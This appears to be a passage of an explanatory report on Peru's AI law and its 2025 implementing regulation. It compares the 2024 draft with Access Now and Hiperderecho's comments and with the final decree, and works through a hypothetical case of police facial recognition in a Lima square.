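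Even complete answers about contracts and protocols would not show how well the systems work. If a city's cameras scanned 100,000 people a day and wrongly flagged one in every thousand, the police would receive 100 false alerts a day, and the contract would not show this. To measure errors, researchers would need records of each alert, how the police responded, and whether the person was on the watchlist. They would also need tests of how often the cameras missed people who were on it.

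Measuring the effect on crime would require comparing areas with and without the cameras, before and after they were installed. Hiperderecho has not done this, so its research can't show whether facial recognition makes Lima safer. The government's claims don't show this either. In July 2025 President Dina Boluarte announced a nationwide system of 2,480 cameras with AI licences, costing more than 86 million soles, and León Pacheco could find no further information about it.

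## What Hiperderecho asked of Peru's AI rules and what was enacted

Peru's AI law is short and mostly promotes the use of AI. Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) appeared in the official gazette on 5 July 2023. It makes the use of AI a matter of national interest in public services, health, education, justice, policing, defence and the economy. Its stated aim is economic and social development that prioritises the person and respects human rights. Its definition of AI is also promotional, describing a technology with the potential to improve people's well-being.

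The law opens with six principles. The one with the most legal weight promotes a risk-based approach, which sorts AI uses by expected harm and sets duties or bans for each tier. The others concern broad participation in policy debates, internet governance, the digital society, ethical development and privacy. Diana Gonzales Delgado, who chaired the committee that approved the bill, said Peru needed specific legislation on the proper use of AI, according to Congreso de la República's *Aprueban el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023). But the law bans no use of AI and sets no penalties. It left nearly all regulation to the executive, which had 90 working days, until about mid-November 2023, to issue a regulation and took almost 22 months longer.

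No reaction by Hiperderecho to the law itself has turned up. The group's detailed views came with the draft regulation.

### The May 2024 comments

The government's draft, *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814* (2024), had four tiers of risk: unacceptable, high, medium and low. It banned uses in the top tier and set ten duties for high-risk systems, but did not define medium or low risk. On 31 May 2024, Franco Giandana Gigena of Access Now and Rubiela Gaspar Clavo of Hiperderecho signed their organizations' joint response, *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024).

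Their best technical point was that the draft put almost every duty on the "implementer", meaning anyone who used an AI system except for purely personal activities. An accountant who worked alone and used a chatbot to draft letters would have been an implementer, and article 20 required implementers to have a diverse, multidisciplinary team to design and develop the system. The comments asked for separate duties for developers, implementers, distributors and importers, and for lighter rules for small companies. They also asked the government to state plainly that the rules covered private companies, and to give existing systems time to adapt.

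Access Now and Hiperderecho's main procedural request was a mandatory human rights impact assessment before anyone deploys a system. The draft mentioned only "ethical impact", without defining it. They distrusted the term because ethics depends on context and competing interests, and pointed to an inventory of more than 170 sets of AI ethics guidelines. A public body could choose whichever guidelines suited it, but it has no such choice about constitutional rights.

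The draft also required public bodies to send the Digital Government Secretariat a list of their AI systems every three months. Hiperderecho welcomed this and asked for a free, machine-readable public register that would also describe each system's tasks, training data and security measures. It objected that one article required human oversight only "when circumstances warrant", although another already required it for every high-risk system. It proposed using the stricter rule in both places and specifying who would oversee the systems and what qualifications they would need.

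Hiperderecho wanted to ban the criminal risk profiling that the draft treated as high risk. It argued that predicting who will offend punishes certain kinds of people before any trial, and that continuing to monitor people who have served their sentences conflicts with the constitutional aim of rehabilitation. Both arguments are good, but they don't support the whole ban Hiperderecho requested, which also covered other software listed in the same item of the draft. That software detects forgeries, checks the reliability of evidence or estimates a person's risk of becoming a victim.

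Access Now and Hiperderecho had a smaller objection to how the draft described generative AI, as AI that can generate or alter content in ways that may mislead people into thinking it authentic. They replied that generative AI has other uses, such as writing software, and that deceptive alteration is the problem of deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered images, audio or video that pass for real recordings. A rule that merges the two would put an honest illustration in the same category as a forged confession.

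### Rights or risks

The most ambitious request in Access Now and Hiperderecho's comments was to replace the risk-based design with a rights-based one, which starts from fundamental rights and does not trade them against aims such as innovation. They argued, in part, that the exceptions and conditions in risk-based laws show people how to avoid the rules. Such laws tend to include exceptions for national security or migration control, and some bans apply only if harm is likely. The draft, for example, banned subliminal manipulation only where it would probably cause considerable harm.

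The executive could hardly have agreed to that request, which should have gone to Congress, because the law promotes a risk-based approach. There are also strong practical reasons for risk tiers. A spam filter needs less scrutiny than a program that cuts off welfare payments, and a regulator with limited staff has to set priorities. The final regulation takes this approach, making safeguards proportional to the level of risk.

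Starting from rights still requires weighing benefits against harms. Hiperderecho uses the proportionality test, whose last step does this. Its comments on the draft also asked for mandatory human oversight of *high-risk* systems and said that impact assessments would help to classify systems correctly. So the disagreement is narrower than the labels suggest, and concerns which uses should be illegal without exception and whether the body deploying a system must first show that it respects people's rights.

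Business groups wanted lighter rules. In *Carta N° 68-2024/DE/COMEXPERU* (2024), ComexPerú, an association that represents companies in foreign trade, opposed a stricter bill in April 2024, before the draft regulation came out for comment. It argued that registration and prior certification would delay new products, that disclosing algorithms would expose trade secrets, and that only large companies could afford to comply. It preferred the OECD's advice to let companies experiment first, and concluded that the state should regulate conduct, not technologies.

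ComexPerú's point about cost is persuasive, and it overlaps with Hiperderecho's request for lighter duties on small firms. Its argument about conduct is weaker. That argument fits a fraudster who clones a voice, but a camera that identifies everyone in a street affects their privacy even when its operator uses it as intended. ComexPerú's appeal to net neutrality is also weak, because that principle concerns how internet providers treat traffic, not whether a product needs a safety check.

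### From the draft to the decree

The government held another consultation in late 2024 and published the final text, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM*, in September 2025.

| Issue | 2024 draft | Request, May 2024 | 2025 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Unacceptable, high, medium, low (arts. 14–15) | A rights-based design, or at least definitions of medium and low risk | Prohibited "misuse", high risk, acceptable risk (arts. 22–24) |
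| Impact assessment | None required; pilots and audits encouraged (art. 24) | Mandatory human rights assessment before deployment | For high-risk systems, mandatory for public bodies (art. 30), voluntary for private ones (art. 32) |
| Biometrics | Identification and categorisation are high risk (art. 14.2.a) | Ban on recognition in public spaces, whatever the purpose | Ban on live identification in public spaces, with exceptions (art. 23.1.e) |
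| Crime prediction | High risk (art. 14.2.i) | Ban | Ban on predictions from profiles or personality traits (art. 23.1.f) |
| Human oversight | "When circumstances warrant" (art. 4.k), but always for high risk (art. 16.1.h) | Always for high risk, with details of who does it | A principle for all systems (art. 7.h); detailed duties for high-risk systems in certain sectors (arts. 28.11, 31.4) |
| Who has duties | Mainly the "implementer" (arts. 3.k, 16, 20) | Separate duties for each actor | Developer, implementer and user defined (art. 6) |
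| Public register | Quarterly list from public bodies (art. 8.2.d) | Free, machine-readable register with technical details | No quarterly list; public bodies must publish the source code of publicly funded systems (art. 28.8) |
| Supervision | By the Secretariat, under later guidelines (art. 17) | Specific supervisory actions | Monitoring, information requests and referrals to other authorities (arts. 34–35) |

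Hiperderecho got part of what it asked for on most of these points, but this doesn't show that its comments caused the changes. Many others took part in the consultations, and the EU's AI Act was an obvious model. The ban on crime prediction closely resembles the European one, as does the accompanying permission for software that helps people assess someone's involvement in an existing crime from verifiable facts. The final text also bans inferring a person's politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, which Hiperderecho had asked for in its comments.

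The government dropped the condition about considerable harm from the ban on manipulation. *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), from CELE, a centre for free expression studies at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, objects that the ban does not distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion and could cover targeted political advertising. A harm threshold gives companies a way to avoid the ban, but it is harder to tell what is illegal without one.

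The impact assessment is the clearest half-measure, because it is required only in the public sector. A public hospital must assess a high-risk diagnostic system before using it, but a private clinic can install the same software without an assessment. The 2024 comments had opposed this difference, since the risk to a patient does not depend on whether the provider is public or private. *IA en el Perú* (León Pacheco, 2025), Hiperderecho's report on the final regulation, counts impact analysis among the key measures for both sectors, but article 32 makes it voluntary for companies. Neither public bodies nor companies have to publish the results. León Pacheco's main criticism was that the rules assume public bodies have reliable data to run AI on, which most of them lack.

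In some respects the final text is weaker than the draft that Hiperderecho criticised. The draft required an independent third party to evaluate the safeguards of every high-risk system, and required implementers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The final text drops both requirements. It also exempts AI used for national defence and security if it respects certain principles. The draft had no such exemption, and Hiperderecho's comments had warned about this kind of exception.

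Access Now and Hiperderecho thought the draft did not cover the courts and asked for separate judicial rules to protect the separation of powers. Their reading is doubtful, because the final text defines public bodies using the same list as the draft and gives the judiciary a deadline. However, the final list of high-risk uses no longer mentions support for judges' decisions. The printed list skips from item b to item e, so the omission may be a drafting error. Software that drafts protection orders would now count as high risk only under a general clause on threats to fundamental rights.

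Supervision remains the weakest part of the regulation. The Secretariat can request information, issue warnings and report officials to the Comptroller General, but the regulation doesn't let it fine anyone. It has to refer suspected breaches to bodies such as the Data Protection Authority, which can penalise a breach of the data law but not a missing impact assessment.

### When the duties begin

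The regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's newsletter *Alerta Legal 26.01.26* (2026). The bans have applied since then. Transparency duties and the specific obligations of public bodies and companies take effect in stages, counted from 10 September 2025, the day after the decree was published.

| Deadline | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Executive, Congress, judiciary, autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
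| September 2027 | Social health insurer, regional governments, public universities, state companies | Transport, commerce and labour; small companies |
| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A to C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| September 2029 | – | All other uses |

These duties are optional for the remaining municipalities, types D to G. The schedule provides time to adapt and treats small firms differently, as Hiperderecho requested, although it delays small firms' duties rather than reducing them.

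The deadline for private companies in economy and finance has passed, Ramirez Huancayo (2026) reported in *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA*. Credit evaluation is high risk, so when a shopkeeper applies for a loan, a large lender must now tell her beforehand what its software does and have trained staff who can overturn the software's decisions. If the software refuses her loan and this affects her human rights, the lender must also explain the main factors behind the refusal. The personal data law did not expressly give her a right to an explanation. She may still have to argue that a refused loan affects a human right, which is easier if she suspects discrimination.

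The decree's definitions of developer and implementer include public bodies, and its timetable applies the transparency article to them. This contradicts CELE's claim that the transparency rules fall mainly on private companies and that the state has no equivalent duties.

### Live facial recognition in a public square

Suppose the police want to install cameras in a square in Lima and check every passer-by's face against a list of wanted people.

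The 2024 draft would have allowed the police to use biometric identification. Because the draft classified it as high risk, they would have had to arrange an independent evaluation, log each use, train the operators and make sure that a person could interrupt the system and correct its results. They would not have needed a judge's permission, and the draft did not limit the crimes they could investigate this way.

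Under Hiperderecho's wording, the cameras would be illegal. The proposed ban covered any use of AI to recognise human traits automatically in public spaces, including faces, voices and ways of walking, whatever the purpose. Access Now and Hiperderecho argued that such systems violate the presumption of innocence and discourage people from using public space freely, to a degree that no purpose justifies. They did not discuss hard cases, such as the first hours of a search for a kidnapped child. Their general distrust of exceptions suggests they would oppose one here too, since a camera network installed for kidnappings would remain available for other uses. But the wording was too broad even for their own purpose. Their explanation referred to real-time recognition, but the proposed text did not, and read literally it would ban unlocking a phone with your face in a park.

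Under the final regulation, whether the police may use the cameras depends on their purpose. An exception allows the system if they are looking for members of an extortion gang as part of a preliminary investigation. The ban should apply if they want to catch anyone on a general list of wanted people, because that search isn't tied to a particular investigation.

The exception is wide, though. It covers serious crimes against life, liberty, property and sexual freedom, as well as drug trafficking, money laundering, illegal mining and crimes against public administration. Peru's criminal code includes violence against and resistance to the authorities in that last category, so the police might try to use the exception at a protest. CELE gives a similar warning about protests and notes that the regulation requires neither a judge's prior authorisation nor independent supervision. According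 to CELE, the EU's exceptions are narrower and cover searches for certain victims, imminent threats to life, terrorism, and locating suspects of listed serious crimes. The Peruvian text also sets no limit on how long the police may scan the square, although everyone who crosses it would be checked in the same way as the suspects.

The ban's wording creates another problem, because it refers to real-time biometric identification "for the categorisation of natural persons". Identification means finding out who someone is, while categorisation means assigning them to a group, such as an age range. The 2024 comments called for separate definitions of the two, but the final text defines neither. The police could argue that matching a face to a name on a list does not categorise anyone, so the ban does not cover their cameras. A court might reject this argument because it would leave the exception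 for criminal investigations with little purpose.

If the police go ahead legally, their duties are also uncertain. Biometric identification is no longer on the list of high-risk uses, so they would need to carry out an impact assessment only if the system fell under the general clause on threats to fundamental rights. It probably would, because that clause covers systems that are likely to discriminate or are hard for people to oversee. The national security exemption probably would not cover the police, because the AI law lists public safety separately from national security and defence.

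### Bills in Congress

The bill that ComexPerú opposed, number 7033/2023-CR, would have gone much further than the regulation. By ComexPerú's account, it would have required developers to register their systems publicly and obtain certification before launch, and required developers, providers and users to take out liability insurance. It would also have let the Secretariat inspect systems and restrict or ban those that broke the rules. Some of this resembles what Hiperderecho requested a few weeks later, but no statement by the group on the bill has been found. In June 2026, CELE still described the 2023 law and its regulation as Peru's general framework for AI.

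Congress has moved faster on crime, passing Ley 32314 in April 2025. The law amends the criminal code and the computer crime law to cover the use of AI, including deepfakes, in committing offences. The distinction from Hiperderecho's 2024 comments is useful here, because a criminal rule needs to depend on deception or harm, not on whether someone used a generative tool.

More recent bills would amend the AI law itself. One, by Congressman Jiménez Heredia, would subject breaches of the law and its regulation to inspection and punishment, which would fill the largest gap in the current system. Another, 13553/2025-CR, would change the article on the Secretariat's role to make implementation gradual and collaborative, according to the Justice Ministry (MINJUSDH), which had to give a legal opinion on it. The executive might also make new rules, since by September 2026 it had asked Congress for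 powers to legislate on cybersecurity and digital governance (Montezuma, 2026, *Tablero digital 2026*).
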